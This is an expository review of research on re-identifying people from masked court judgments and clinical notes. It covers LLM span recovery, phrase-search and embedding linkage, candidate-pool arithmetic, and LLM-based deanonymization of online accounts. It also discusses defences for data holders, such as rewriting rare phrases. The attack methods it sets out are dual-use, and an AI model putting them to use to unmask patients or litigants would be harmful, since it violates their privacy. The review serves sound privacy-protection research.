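An example in the paper shows how this happens. A judgment against Poland opens with the case number, the applicant's name, the date of the application and the name of the Polish government's agent. At L3, GLM named the agent correctly but filled in the number, name and date of a different Polish applicant. At L4, it still gave the other applicant's details, even though the collection now included the right judgment. The court opens its judgments with nearly the same sentence, so once the number, name and date are masked, little is left to identify the case. A passage from the wrong judgment can then look as relevant as one from the right judgment.

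Charpentier and Lison's results for the judgments don't support their conclusion that an adversary with only modest background knowledge can recover most quasi-identifiers. GLM recovered 12.1% of the quasi-identifiers exactly at L2 and 15.4% at L3, and Mistral did no better. Token recall, which gives credit for partly correct guesses, was higher, but even Mistral's best result without the original judgment was 49.3%. L4 was the only level at which either model recovered most quasi-identifiers by either measure, and there the adversary has the original judgment, which is more than modest knowledge.

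The claim fits some details in the clinical notes better. At L3, GLM recovered more than half of the towns, nationalities, organisations and times of day. However, Charpentier and Lison did not divide the masked spans in the notes into direct and quasi-identifiers, and at L3 the adversary often has other notes about the same patient.

### Why the larger model did worse with the originals

GLM made better use of the same documents than Mistral, which has about 36 times as many parameters. On the judgments, the two had nearly equal exact-match scores at L1 and L2, and GLM was slightly ahead at L3. At L4, GLM recovered 66.0% of the spans and Mistral 37.3%. The difference was larger on the clinical notes, where GLM recovered 90.9% and Mistral 30.2%.

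Part of this difference comes from wording, because GLM had been trained to give the missing words exactly, while Mistral tended to rephrase them. Token recall at L4 on the judgments was 70.3% for Mistral and 75.1% for GLM, a difference of 5 points instead of 29. In an extreme case, Mistral matched none of the percentages in the clinical notes exactly at L4, yet everything in its guesses also appeared in the originals. That could happen if the model wrote "40" where the note had "40%", which would tell an adversary just as much.

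Token recall can also overstate how much an adversary recovers. It measures how much of the guess appears in the original, so guessing "2003" for "22 January 2003" gets a full score. With no documents, Mistral matched 0.01% of the dates in the judgments exactly but had a token recall of 37% on them, presumably because many guesses contained a common month or year. Mistral's overall token recall on the judgments rises from 25% at L1 to 47% at L2, but the 25% already includes many such chance matches.

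Wording explains only part of the gap, because Mistral also had much lower token recall than GLM on the clinical notes, at 58% against 93%. Charpentier and Lison suspect that Mistral could not tell which of several similar notes was relevant. It received the ten highest-ranked passages for each span, while GLM received one or two. When the collection included the original document, the top passage usually contained the answer, so the other nine may have hindered Mistral more than they helped.

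Adding documents can cause a similar problem. Mistral recovered 5.7% of the direct identifiers in the judgments at L2 but only 0.9% at L3, although the L3 collection included everything in L2. The added judgments probably pushed the summaries and generated articles about the right case down the ranking. For this program, the four levels are therefore a better guide to what was in the collection than to what the model read.

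### Can a stronger model make up for missing knowledge?

In October, Charpentier and Lison (2025) tested newer models on the same 127 judgments in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*. They used two versions of Qwen3, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version answers directly, while the other is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They gave each version either general documents, again including articles generated from the test cases, or a collection that also contained the original judgments.

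They also varied the order in which the program filled in the spans. It could work from top to bottom, from bottom to top, at random, or from the span the model was most certain about to the one it was least certain about. Then they combined the guesses from several orders by a vote, in which a guess counted for more if the model had given it a higher probability. The exact-match results were:

| Model and method | General documents | Originals included |
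|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, most certain first | 12.1% | 42.8% |
| Reasoning, most certain first | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Direct answers, combined orders | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning, combined orders | 15.3% | 57.2% |

With the combined orders, reasoning added 0.8 points when the adversary had general documents and 8.5 points with the originals. Having the originals instead of general documents added 34 points for the direct model and 42 for the reasoning model.

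The combined results probably understate what reasoning contributed. Judging by the reported computing times, the direct model's vote combined about a dozen runs for each collection and the reasoning model's only four, since reasoning took about 25 times as long. In a fairer comparison, with both models using the same single order, reasoning added between 1.8 and 2.6 points with general documents and between 6.6 and 17.1 with the originals. Charpentier and Lison ran each test once, so the smaller gains could partly be chance.

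Knowledge mattered more than reasoning in both comparisons, but the size of the difference depends on the steps that Charpentier and Lison chose. Going from general documents to the originals is the largest possible increase in knowledge, because the originals contain every answer. The increase in model strength was modest, from one version of a small model to another of the same size.

A fairer comparison would set a realistic gain in knowledge against a large gain in model strength, but the first experiment includes only the former. Adding other people's judgments raised GLM's score by 3 points and Mistral's by 0.4. With general documents, reasoning raised scores by about as much.

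Reasoning and background knowledge also seem to work together. Reasoning helped most when the answer was in the collection, perhaps because the model could then compare similar passages and reject those from the wrong case. Mistral, which does not reason in this way, had trouble telling such passages apart.

With the originals, the follow-up also reversed which details were easier to recover. The reasoning model recovered 81.5% of direct identifiers and 55.2% of quasi-identifiers, whereas GLM had recovered 28.6% and 68.9%. Charpentier and Lison don't explain the reversal. They had also retrained the passage search and given it longer passages, which may have helped it to tell one Polish applicant's judgment from another's. If so, the first experiment's low figure for direct identifiers reflected a weakness of its search program, and data holders should not count on names being especially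 hard to recover. With general documents, still no version recovered more than 7.5% of direct identifiers.

Tests of more capable models also suggest that they recover little masked text without background documents. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, recovered less than 10% of the redacted words when it saw only the text around them. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that a Claude model recovered 1.53% of the values behind placeholders in a trial of 100 queries. The court experiments used different texts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but an adversary who has only the masked text does poorly in all of these tests.

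The results for small models may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. A large model is trained on much of the public web, so it may already have information about a well-documented person without retrieving anything. L1 would then no longer represent an adversary without background knowledge. Even the small models' training data may include the court judgments, which the court publishes online.

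The search was also very simple, because the program chose its 100 documents once, before filling in any spans. A person who worked out that the patient was an organist would then search for organists, and AI models with web access can do the same. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes an earlier system, built on large language models, that re-identified 9 of 33 scientists from the collection of interviews that Li had used. That result concerns identifying people rather than recovering spans, but it is a reason not to treat a small model's low span-recovery score as reassuring.

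Even with its simple search, the program retrieved far more information than it used. At L2 in the first experiment, the missing words appeared in the retrieved documents for 64.5% of the masked spans in the judgments, but GLM recovered only 11.3% of the spans. Some of those appearances were accidental, so even a perfect reader would not have reached 64.5% from these documents alone. Still, a much better model could probably have recovered far more than 11.3% from the same documents.

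### An adversary who knows three facts

All the adversaries so far had documents, but the churchgoer and the colleague have only what they know about Farrow. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how much an adversary who starts with a few facts about one person in a masked collection could learn from it.

They broke each original record into separate statements and gave the adversary three of them. A search program used these to find the best-matching masked record. A language model then compared that record with the remaining statements to judge how much the adversary could infer about the person.

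Suppose a colleague knows that Farrow plays the organ, was hurt during a rehearsal and has a twin sister. The masked note still mentions the organ loft, the rehearsal and the twin, so a search for these facts should find it. The colleague then learns from the unmasked text that Farrow broke her left wrist and stayed in hospital overnight. An attack can therefore reveal what the patient would have wanted to keep private without recovering any masked words.

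In the March 2026 version of their paper, Xin and colleagues report that an adversary could still infer 74% of the information in a set of medical texts after commercial software masked them. The software did not necessarily protect the other 26%, because an adversary can also miss information by picking the wrong record.

The adversary's success also depends on which facts they know, and Xin and colleagues report the rate of successful linkage separately for different choices of facts. If the colleague knew only that Farrow was a woman in her sixties who had broken a wrist, many of Holm Street's notes would fit, but knowing only about the organ loft might be enough to find the right one. A fact is less useful once the hospital has masked it. Knowing that Farrow lives in Wexcombe doesn't help anyone search notes where placeholders have replaced every town.

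The 74% can't be compared with Charpentier and Lison's exact-match scores because it includes information that the software wasn't meant to hide. The medical texts were exam questions for doctors, which describe a patient's age, symptoms and habits but rarely give a name. This left little to remove for software designed to remove names and addresses. The software might remove a larger share of the information from ordinary hospital notes.

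The adversary in this test also had advantages over a real colleague. The three facts came from the target's own record, so they were correct, and the record was certain to be in the collection. A colleague might misremember which month Farrow fell, or know something the doctor never wrote down. But someone who has worked beside Farrow for years probably knows more than three facts about her.

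## What can someone who holds the original document do with the masked version?

A records clerk who can open Edda Farrow's original note may still have reason to study the masked version if it adds information or if the clerk has only part of the original. Researchers often add information to records before sharing them, and many people have only part of an original.

### What a match can reveal

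Suppose researchers receive Holm Street's masked notes, test blood samples from the same patients, and publish each note with the patient's genetic risk of dementia. A clerk who matches the published note to Farrow's original learns her risk, which the hospital's own files don't contain.

Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010), in *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy*, measured how often such a match would be possible, using the records of 2,800 Vanderbilt patients in a genetic study. More than 96% of the records had a combination of diagnosis codes that was unique among 1.2 million patients. Anyone with access to the identified hospital records could have used the codes to find these people in the research data, which in studies of this kind can include DNA sequences. Merging the codes into broader categories barely helped, and preventing the matches would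 have meant removing over 99% of the three-digit codes. These records were lists of codes rather than text, but doctors' notes usually describe the same diagnoses in words.

The adversary's copy can come from outside a hospital. Managed Healthcare Executive's *deidentified health data not so deidentified after all* describes a hypothetical employer whose wellness programme collects data such as step counts and heart rates. If an employee also takes part in a medical study that releases the same measurements, the employer could match the two datasets and learn that she has HIV.

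The hospital's choice of which documents to release can also reveal information. Holm Street might publish the fracture notes of everyone who later entered treatment for alcohol dependence. Farrow's note doesn't mention alcohol, but a colleague who has a copy and finds the masked version in the collection learns about the treatment. Releasing an AI model instead of the notes doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone with a patient's note can often tell whether the model's training data included it, as Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found in *De-identification is not enough*.

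A match can harm the patient even when the adversary learns nothing new. A former employee with a grudge could publish patients' names next to Holm Street's released notes to show how badly the hospital had protected their privacy. *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) mentions this motive and describes the harm as damage to the data holder's reputation, but readers of the list would also learn the patients' diagnoses.

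### Who has the originals?

Clinic staff have the easiest access because they can look up records at work. Patients often have copies of their own letters and may have given them to an employer or insurer. If Farrow sued the church over the state of its organ loft, the lawyers on both sides would probably receive her hospital notes. A former employee might have kept a few files, or might remember only some of the wording. Someone who bought a stolen archive could have every original but would probably not know any of the patients.

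Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015), in *Is it possible to recover personal health information*, tested how much access to hospital records helps someone identify patients. They gave six people 60 French hospital documents in which software had replaced names, dates and other details with realistic substitutes. The software had missed about 10% of the identifying details, leaving them unchanged. With a search engine and a reverse telephone directory, the participants could identify the hospital but none of the patients.

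One participant was a clinician at that hospital who could use its record system. The clinician worked out approximate dates of stay and diagnosis codes from the documents, entered them into the system, and identified two patients, one in 20 minutes and the other in 30. The relevant test sets contained 15 documents about each of these two patients. The clinician did not identify anyone from a single document alone.

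Grouin and colleagues deliberately included documents that the software was likely to handle badly, and they say the identifications depended on original dates it had left in. More careful masking might have protected both patients. On the other hand, the hospital's system returned a record only after the user had entered enough details about the patient. If it had allowed full-text search, an unusual phrase from one document might have been enough to find the record.

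Remembering a patient is much less useful for re-identifying masked text than having the original record. In *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?* (Meystre, Shen and colleagues, 2014), 19 doctors at a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City read masked discharge summaries for 86 recent patients of their department. At least two doctors read each summary. The doctors thought they recognised four of the patients, but each time they gave the wrong name or could not remember one.

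*Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress* describes a simulation in which nurses did better than the doctors. The nurses could usually tell which patient a nameless message was about, and one pointed out that she had only eight patients on her unit. They were following patients currently in their care, while the doctors were trying to recall people who had been on the ward one to three months before the study began.

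### Searching for a phrase

Someone who has the original documents can match a masked one to its source by searching for phrases that the masking left in, without remembering anything about the person. Weitzenboeck, Lison and colleagues (2022) worked through an example in *The GDPR and Unstructured Data*, using 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. NAV's *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?* retells it. They took a judgment about a widower whom the British authorities had refused a benefit, and masked the names, places, dates and amounts. The masked text still contained the phrase "was advised that an appeal against", which appears in only one of the 13,759 judgments. Two shorter phrases, "rejected his claim" and "could not be accepted", each appear in several judgments, but only one judgment contains both.

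Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, describe phrase search in three steps:

1. The adversary picks one or more unmasked phrases from the masked text.
2. The adversary searches the originals for documents that contain all of these phrases.
3. If fewer than k documents contain them, the search counts as a successful linkage. With k = 2, only one document may remain.

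Lison and Anderson indexed every sequence of one to eight words in 13,759 of the court's judgments from 1961 to 2020, recording which judgments contained each one. The index has 58.3 million different sequences. Of the eight-word sequences, 93% appear in only one judgment, as do 60% of the single words.

The 93% overstates the chance that a phrase picked at random from a masked judgment will be unique. The index counts each different sequence once, so a stock phrase that the court repeats in thousands of judgments counts the same as one it used once. Many of the unique sequences also contain names or dates that masking would remove. However, the adversary needs only one unique phrase, and a 750-word judgment, which is about average in Lison and Anderson's test, contains hundreds of eight-word sequences.

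Holm Street could use such an index to check Farrow's note. Suppose that its archive has 1,000 notes, that hers is number 348, and that four phrases in the masked version are fairly unusual:

| Phrase in the masked note | Original notes that contain it |
|---|---|
| "organ loft" | 348 |
| "twin sister" | 205, 348 |
| "during a rehearsal" | 112, 348, 507 |
| "broken left wrist" | 112, 348, 731 |

With k = 2, "organ loft" is enough to link the note. Each of the other phrases appears in at least two notes, but "twin sister" combined with either of the last two leaves only note 348. The hospital could therefore rewrite the two most revealing phrases:

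> NAME, aged AGE, OCCUPATION, of TOWN, came to HOSPITAL on DATE after a fall from a gallery during a rehearsal. An X-ray showed a broken left wrist. A relative drove her home the next morning.

If the rest of the wording is common, a phrase search now leads to notes 112 and 348, which satisfies k = 2. With k = 5, the hospital would also have to rewrite "during a rehearsal" and "broken left wrist", because each appears in fewer than five notes.

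An index of this kind also helps against people who know only a little of the original. Lison and Anderson give the example of an adversary who knows that a hospital treated someone with a rare disease. If only one original mentions the disease and the masked version still names it, the adversary can find the right note without seeing the archive. Similarly, someone who knows a doctor's writing style could use a distinctive sentence to find that doctor's patient.

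### Rewriting the rare phrases

The simplest defence is to mask every phrase that could link the masked version to the original. NAV shows the result for the widower's judgment. Apart from function words such as articles and prepositions, only "applicant", "born", "lives" and "law" remain, so a reader could not tell what the case was about.

Lison and Anderson therefore had a language model reword the phrases instead. Their program looks up the phrases from a masked document in the index and lists those that appear in fewer than k originals. It then gives a small language model, Qwen3-4B, a few sentences at a time and tells it which phrases to change. If the model can't reword a phrase, for instance because it names an organisation, the model inserts a placeholder. The program checks the new text and repeats the process until no listed phrase is left or the model has failed repeatedly. A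 stricter version also checks combinations of two or three phrases, as in Farrow's note, and rewrites the shortest phrase in each combination that links.

They tested this on 252 judgments and 250 Wikipedia biographies, after masking both with Presidio, an existing de-identification tool. They compared it with three other methods:

- Plain paraphrasing used the same language model but didn't tell it which phrases were rare.
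- Synonym replacement used a dictionary and a set of rules.
- Differentially private rewriting replaced words at random under the kind of guarantee described earlier, with ε set to 10 or 100.

The table shows the results for the judgments with k = 2. The first column of figures gives the share of linkable phrases that remained after rewriting, and the second gives the share of linkable phrases and combinations that remained. Similarity of meaning compares the text before and after rewriting, with a maximum score of 1. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so a lower figure usually means more natural writing.

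| Method | Single phrases left | Including combinations | Similarity of meaning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrasing | 59.7% | 69.5% | 0.974 | 12.6 |
| Synonym replacement | 34.8% | 61.5% | 0.992 | 20.4 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.358 | 2,736 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 100 | 6.5% | 13.0% | 0.769 | 171 |
| Targeted rewriting, single phrases | 0.1% | 43.2% | 0.987 | 14.2 |
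| Targeted rewriting, with combinations | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.959 | 15.0 |

Plain paraphrasing failed because the model changed many common phrases but kept most of the rare ones. Differential privacy with ε = 10 removed slightly more links than the targeted method but made the text unreadable. With ε = 100, the formal guarantee is practically worthless, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^100, and the text was still garbled. In one judgment about a Polish prisoner, the prisoner's lawyer became a comedian, and "three counts of battery and robbery" became "43 monsters of battery and robbers".

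The similarity scores don't show whether a text is still accurate. Synonym replacement has the highest score in the table, but it turned the same prisoner's crimes into "bombardment and looting". The targeted method produced "assault and theft", which reads well but is also wrong. Robbery, unlike theft, normally involves force or a threat, and a lawyer reading the judgment would need to know which it was. A hospital that used this method would need someone to check the rewritten notes against the originals.

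Lison and Anderson say the method removes around 99.8% of the links. This percentage counts phrases rather than documents, and one remaining phrase can be enough to link a masked document to its original. The program listed about 40 rare phrases in the Polish judgment. If other judgments had about as many, and the remaining 0.2% were scattered at random, roughly one judgment in twelve would still contain a linkable phrase. The true share of judgments could be lower, since the model's failures probably cluster in a few difficult documents.

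Checking combinations of phrases makes a large difference. When the program checked only single phrases, 43.2% of the links in the wider count survived. The stricter check averaged 53 seconds per document instead of 16, which is still practical, but it also removed more content. In the Polish judgment, it masked the names of courts and prisons that the simpler version had kept.

The biographies' similarity score fell further, to 0.733 with the stricter check, because many of the rare phrases were names or specific terms that the model could not reword. Medical notes might have the same problem. If the phrase that links a note to its original is the name of a rare disease, the hospital can't remove the link without hiding the diagnosis from researchers who want to study it.

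### Matching by meaning

The rewritten version of Farrow's note satisfied k = 2 because a phrase search led to two originals. A clerk with access to the archive could read both. If note 112 describes a dancer who tripped on stage, the clerk will know that the note about a fall from a gallery is Farrow's.

A program can make this kind of comparison for a whole archive by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

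cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The masked note has the embedding (4, 1), its original has (5, 1) and an unrelated note has (1, 4). The similarity between the masked note and its original is (20 + 1) / (√17 × √26), or about 0.999. For the unrelated note it is (4 + 4) / (√17 × √17), or about 0.47. The adversary picks the original with the highest score.

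Lison and Anderson found that the correct original ranked first in the vast majority of cases in both collections. It remained close to the masked text even after many rounds of rewriting. This is unsurprising because they had told the language model to preserve meaning, which is what the embeddings measure.

They then masked more and more of the words in the court judgments to see when the matching would fail. The original usually stayed among the closest matches until about half the words were masked, by which point the text was barely readable. A data holder could also confuse the matching by adding false details to the document or changing the events it describes, but then a researcher or lawyer could no longer rely on it.

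Lison and Anderson consider this threat less pressing than phrase search. An adversary needs the full text of the originals to calculate their embeddings, and few people have it. Phrase search requires little technical skill and can work with a few remembered or overheard phrases. NAV also considers it very unlikely in most cases that anyone but the data owner has the originals.

This argument works well for strangers, but it is weaker for hospital staff or someone with a stolen archive. They have the full text, and programs that calculate embeddings are free and easy to use. Rewriting rare phrases gives little protection against them because they can match by meaning instead. Rewriting is more useful against a former employee who remembers some of the wording, or an acquaintance who knows about a rare diagnosis.

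Someone who knows only part of the original can also find the masked version by a cruder match on meaning, as in the three-fact test by Xin and colleagues. A coworker who knows that Farrow fell during a rehearsal might still find her rewritten note, even though it no longer contains the words "organ loft".

### A stress test or a forecast?

The assumption that the adversary has every original comes partly from cryptography. Cipher designers plan for a knowledgeable attacker and ask, for example, whether a cipher remains secure when the attacker already has some messages in both plain and encrypted form. *New Directions in Anonymization* (2015) applies this idea to tables, where it leads to the maximum-knowledge attacker described earlier.

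The paper tests this adversary on 20 invented records, each with three numbers. A data holder alters the records before release. The adversary links five records correctly and 11 wrongly, and finds more than one match for the other four, but can't tell which links are correct. To check them, the adversary makes up records by mixing values from the originals. These fakes match the released data about as closely as the real records do, so a close match could easily be a coincidence.

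The result of this stress test is reassuring about adversaries who know less, but it doesn't cover information the data holder added later. For example, if genetic test results were among the additions, a relative who knows Farrow's result could use it to find her note, even though a clerk with only the original could not.

Text rarely passes such a test, because a long and unusual sentence is unlikely to match by coincidence, as a few rounded numbers might. Matching by meaning works until about half the words are gone, so carefully and carelessly masked notes are both likely to fail. A pass-or-fail result is therefore little help to a hospital deciding which note to release. Graded results, such as the share of linkable phrases that remain, are more useful for comparing methods.

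Test results also depend on what information the tester gives the adversary. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes an audit that lists the people an attack can't rule out, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. The auditor compares the masked text with a database of profiles, which may come from original text, metadata or older documents. If the profiles come from the originals, a short list shows the risk only in the worst case, where the adversary has the originals too.

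To turn a stress test into a forecast, the data holder must also estimate how likely an adversary is to have the originals. Suppose a program can match 95% of Holm Street's masked notes to their originals, and the hospital thinks there is a 2% chance that an outsider will steal the archive in the next five years. If the thief is certain to try matching the notes, the chance that any particular note will be matched this way is 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%. The thief would already have Farrow's name and diagnosis from the archive, so the masked release would add to the harm only if it contained information that the archive didn't.

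A clerk at Holm Street already has the originals, so the hospital would have to estimate how likely the clerk is to look for Farrow's note. That depends on what the researchers have added to it and on whether the clerk has any reason to want to know.

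## How does the number of possible people limit the naming of one?

A clerk who matches Edda Farrow's masked note to its original usually finds her name there. An adversary without the original has to pick her out of the candidate set, or pool, which is everyone the note could describe. A clue that fits hundreds of people in one pool may fit only Farrow in another.

### Counting the people who fit

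Suppose a note shows that a patient is a woman of 61 who works as an organist, and the adversary knows that she lives in a city of 600,000 people. If half the residents are female, one in 80 is aged 61 and one in 2,000 is an organist, the number of people who fit is

600,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1.9

Another adversary doesn't know the patient's occupation but knows that she was one of 400 people who stayed on a particular ward. Sex and age alone then leave

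400 × 1/2 × 1/80 = 2.5

The two adversaries are about equally close to identifying her, although one knows an unusual fact about her and the other knows only where she stayed.

Multiplying the shares assumes that sex, age and occupation are independent, which they rarely are. The city has about 300 organists. If organists tend to be older, so that 4% of them are 61 rather than 1.25%, six women fit the description. For a 19-year-old organist, the formula would instead underestimate the risk of identification.

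The result is also only an average. The patient herself certainly fits, so an adversary can single her out only if no one else does. Each of the other 599,999 residents has a 1 in 320,000 chance of fitting, so the chance that none of them fits is (1 − 1/320,000)^599,999, or about 15%. On the ward, the chance that no one else fits is about 8%. Both adversaries will therefore usually have a short list of women and no way to choose between them.

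Privacy researchers often do this arithmetic in bits. One bit of information halves the number of possible people. A detail that fits a share p of the population supplies log₂(1/p) bits, and singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits. The details then add up instead of multiplying:

| | City of 600,000 | Ward of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| From sex | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| From age | 6.3 | 6.3 |
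| From occupation | 11.0 | not known |
| Bits still missing | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Knowing that the patient was on the ward shrinks the pool from 600,000 people to 400, which provides 10.6 bits of information. That is nearly as much as her occupation provides, and it comes from the adversary's background knowledge rather than the note.

Calculating how many people fit a masked text requires knowing how common each detail is. Statistical offices publish figures for age and sex, but nobody has figures for details such as a fall from an organ loft. Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, concludes that k-anonymity is impossible to estimate for ordinary text because background knowledge is hard to quantify. Researchers have therefore mostly given a program a masked text and a list of people, and counted how often it picks the right person.

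### Ranking 127 names

Charpentier and Lison ran such a test after their span-recovery experiment. They gave a small language model each masked text, with the program's guesses filled in, and a list of names that always included the right one. They had trained the model to score the right name above the wrong ones. The list had 127 names for the court judgments, one for each case, and 85 for the clinical notes, one for each fictional patient.

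The table shows the results with GLM, the smaller of the two infilling models. "Masked" means the ranking model received the text with its placeholders still in place, and L1 to L4 are the same four levels of background documents as before.

| Texts and measure | Chance | Masked | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court, right name first | 0.8% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 7.1% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
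| Court, right name in top ten | 7.9% | 28.3% | 32.3% | 31.5% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Clinical, right name first | 1.2% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 49.3% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Clinical, right name in top ten | 11.8% | 57.0% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 77.9% | 98.7% |

The court figures up to L3 differ by only a few judgments on both measures. Only the original judgment made a clear difference.

More surprisingly, the ranking model beat chance on judgments with every marked detail masked. One likely reason is that names can indicate nationality. Charpentier and Lison's example of a Polish judgment still contains "Republic of Poland" after masking. If ten of the 127 applicants had Polish names, a model that ranked those ten first would place the right person in the top ten for every Polish case, without using any information specific to that person. Charpentier and Lison don't report testing this explanation.

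The model also had only the names of the people on the list. Charpentier and Lison suggest that it would need more background information to do better. A person with the same 127 names could look each one up and compare what they found with the judgment. The test therefore overstates the risk of re-identification by using an unusually short list, and understates it by giving the adversary unusually little background knowledge.

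Charpentier and Lison conclude that the risk of singling someone out stays fairly small unless the adversary has the original text or can narrow the candidates to a small set, "as in the clinical notes". But the clinical notes had 85 candidates and the judgments had 127, a difference of only about half a bit of information. That is too little to explain why the right name came first for 46% of the masked notes and 5.5% of the masked judgments. They also suggest, more convincingly, that GPT-4 may have left cues in the notes that no real note would contain, because it wrote them from simulated records.

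Real adversaries seldom have such a short list. The 127 judgments were a test sample, and someone who comes across one of them has no reason to consider only those applicants. Lison and Anderson's index covers 13,759 of the court's judgments. Ten names drawn at random from that many cases would include the right one 0.07% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the 127. People who do have a short list usually have inside knowledge, like the nurse who had eight patients on her unit.

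### Choosing from a closed list

In *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents*, Manzanares-Salor, Sánchez and Lison (2024) gave the adversary a document about each person on the list, which the ranking model lacked. They trained a program on these documents to identify which person a passage describes. The program then matched each masked text to one person on the list. Their score, text re-identification risk, is the share of correct matches.

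They tested it on 50 popular film actors. The background document for each actor was the main body of a Wikipedia article, and the masked text was the summary at the top of the same article. CRISES Research Group's *Text Re-Identification (TRI)*, the documentation for the program, gives the results of an example run:

| Version of the summary | Correct picks out of 50 names |
|---|---|
| Unmasked | 100% |
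| Masked by five programs that look for names, places and similar terms | 60% to 88% |
| Masked by people | 10% |
| Chance | 2% |

These scores are useful for comparing masking methods, since every method was tested on the same list, but they are a poor estimate of how many people a stranger could name. The program only had to choose from 50 actors, and the two halves of a Wikipedia article tend to mention the same films and prizes. Evert calls this kind of test artificial, because court verdicts are often about ordinary people who have left little information online.

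Manzanares-Salor and colleagues also prepared longer lists. One has about 500 actors, including all 50 targets. Another list of about 500 includes only 40 of the targets, and a list of about 2,000 includes 42. The program can only pick someone on its list, so it can score at most 80% with the second list and 84% with the third. An adversary can fail because there are too many other candidates or because the right person isn't on the list. A list that includes every target tests only the first kind of failure.

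*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) applies the same score to 1,268 European Court judgments. It rejects the assumption that an adversary knows only the people in the released collection as unrealistic, so the experimenters doubled the list to 2,536 people. However, doubling the list means the adversary needs only one more bit of information to identify someone, and knowing the applicant's sex would supply it. The program also used the first tenth of each ruling, excluding the section on procedure, as its background documents, so this adversary already had part of the original text.

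The number of candidates matters much more for some texts than for others. In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested hospital admission notes with 50 and with 500 candidates. They had no outside information about the patients, so they used a language model to write a short background text about each patient from the original note. They then altered the notes, had the model write new background texts from them, and measured how often a program could identify the patient each new text described.

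| Version of the notes | 50 candidates | 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary de-identification | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Indirect identifiers rewritten at random | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| Every word rewritten at random | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Chance | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are unsurprising, since the notes came from a database that was already de-identified and both background texts described the same version. Still, having ten times as many candidates made almost no difference to the scores, which shows that a long list does little to protect patients when the adversary's knowledge closely matches the text. Singling out one patient among 500 takes 9 bits of information, and an admission note full of family details, habits and dates supplies far more.

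In the second row, Baroud and colleagues used a differentially private method to replace words only in phrases about topics such as family, work or criminal history. With those clues weakened, the longer list cut the program's success by more than two thirds. A large pool and careful editing therefore work best together. The method in the bottom row rewrites everything, which brought the adversary close to chance but damaged the text much more.

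### From a thousand candidates to a million

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with AI agents on the open web and several tests with fixed pools of candidates, some far larger than 2,000. The researchers used online profiles and comments instead of masked documents, but pool size should have a similar kind of effect.

In one test, researchers took the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the right answers because these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum. Before the test, they removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. A program compared summaries of the accounts by meaning to make a shortlist, and language models then chose the best match or gave no answer.

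The program could give no answer, so Lermen and colleagues had to fix how readily it answered. They set it so that 90% of its answers were correct and then measured the share of people it correctly identified, which is called recall at 90% precision.

| Accounts in the pool | Shortlist plus language models | Search by meaning alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
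| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The stronger method's recall fell by only 13 points when the pool grew 89-fold, from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts. Recall fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the pool size, by about 9 points for each tenfold increase.

One reason this decline is slow is probably that extra candidates mainly make it harder to identify people who resemble them. Adding 9,000 strangers to a pool will bring in many more software engineers who live in London and like cycling, but probably no second organist with a twin sister. People with ordinary profiles become hard to find while the pool is still small, and the people who can still be found as it grows have combinations of details that are rare in a pool of any size.

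Lermen and colleagues found the same pattern on Reddit. They split the comments of several thousand users into an older and a newer part, a year apart, and tried to match 5,000 of the older parts to the right newer ones. With 10,000 candidates, their strongest method found 67% of the users at 90% precision. An older technique that compares only which forums people post in found 0.4%. The researchers extrapolate that their method would find about 35% with a million candidates, but they describe this estimate as coarse, with large margins of error.

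That caution is justified. The line they fitted to the LinkedIn results is

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of accounts. If N is the population of the world, about 8 billion, the formula still gives a recall of 10%. The corresponding line for search by meaning alone reaches zero at about 7 million accounts and would be negative after that, which is impossible. The true curves must bend somewhere, and nobody can tell from pools of up to 89,000 where they do.

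In 2025 Luc Rocher and colleagues published a scaling law for this problem, a two-parameter curve that researchers fit to an identification technique's accuracy on small groups to predict its accuracy on much larger ones. Because the curve models a probability, it can't drop below zero as a straight line can. Lermen and colleagues used a straight line, so their figure of 35% for a million candidates is better taken as a sign that the attack would still work on many people than as a precise estimate.

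### When the target may not be in the pool

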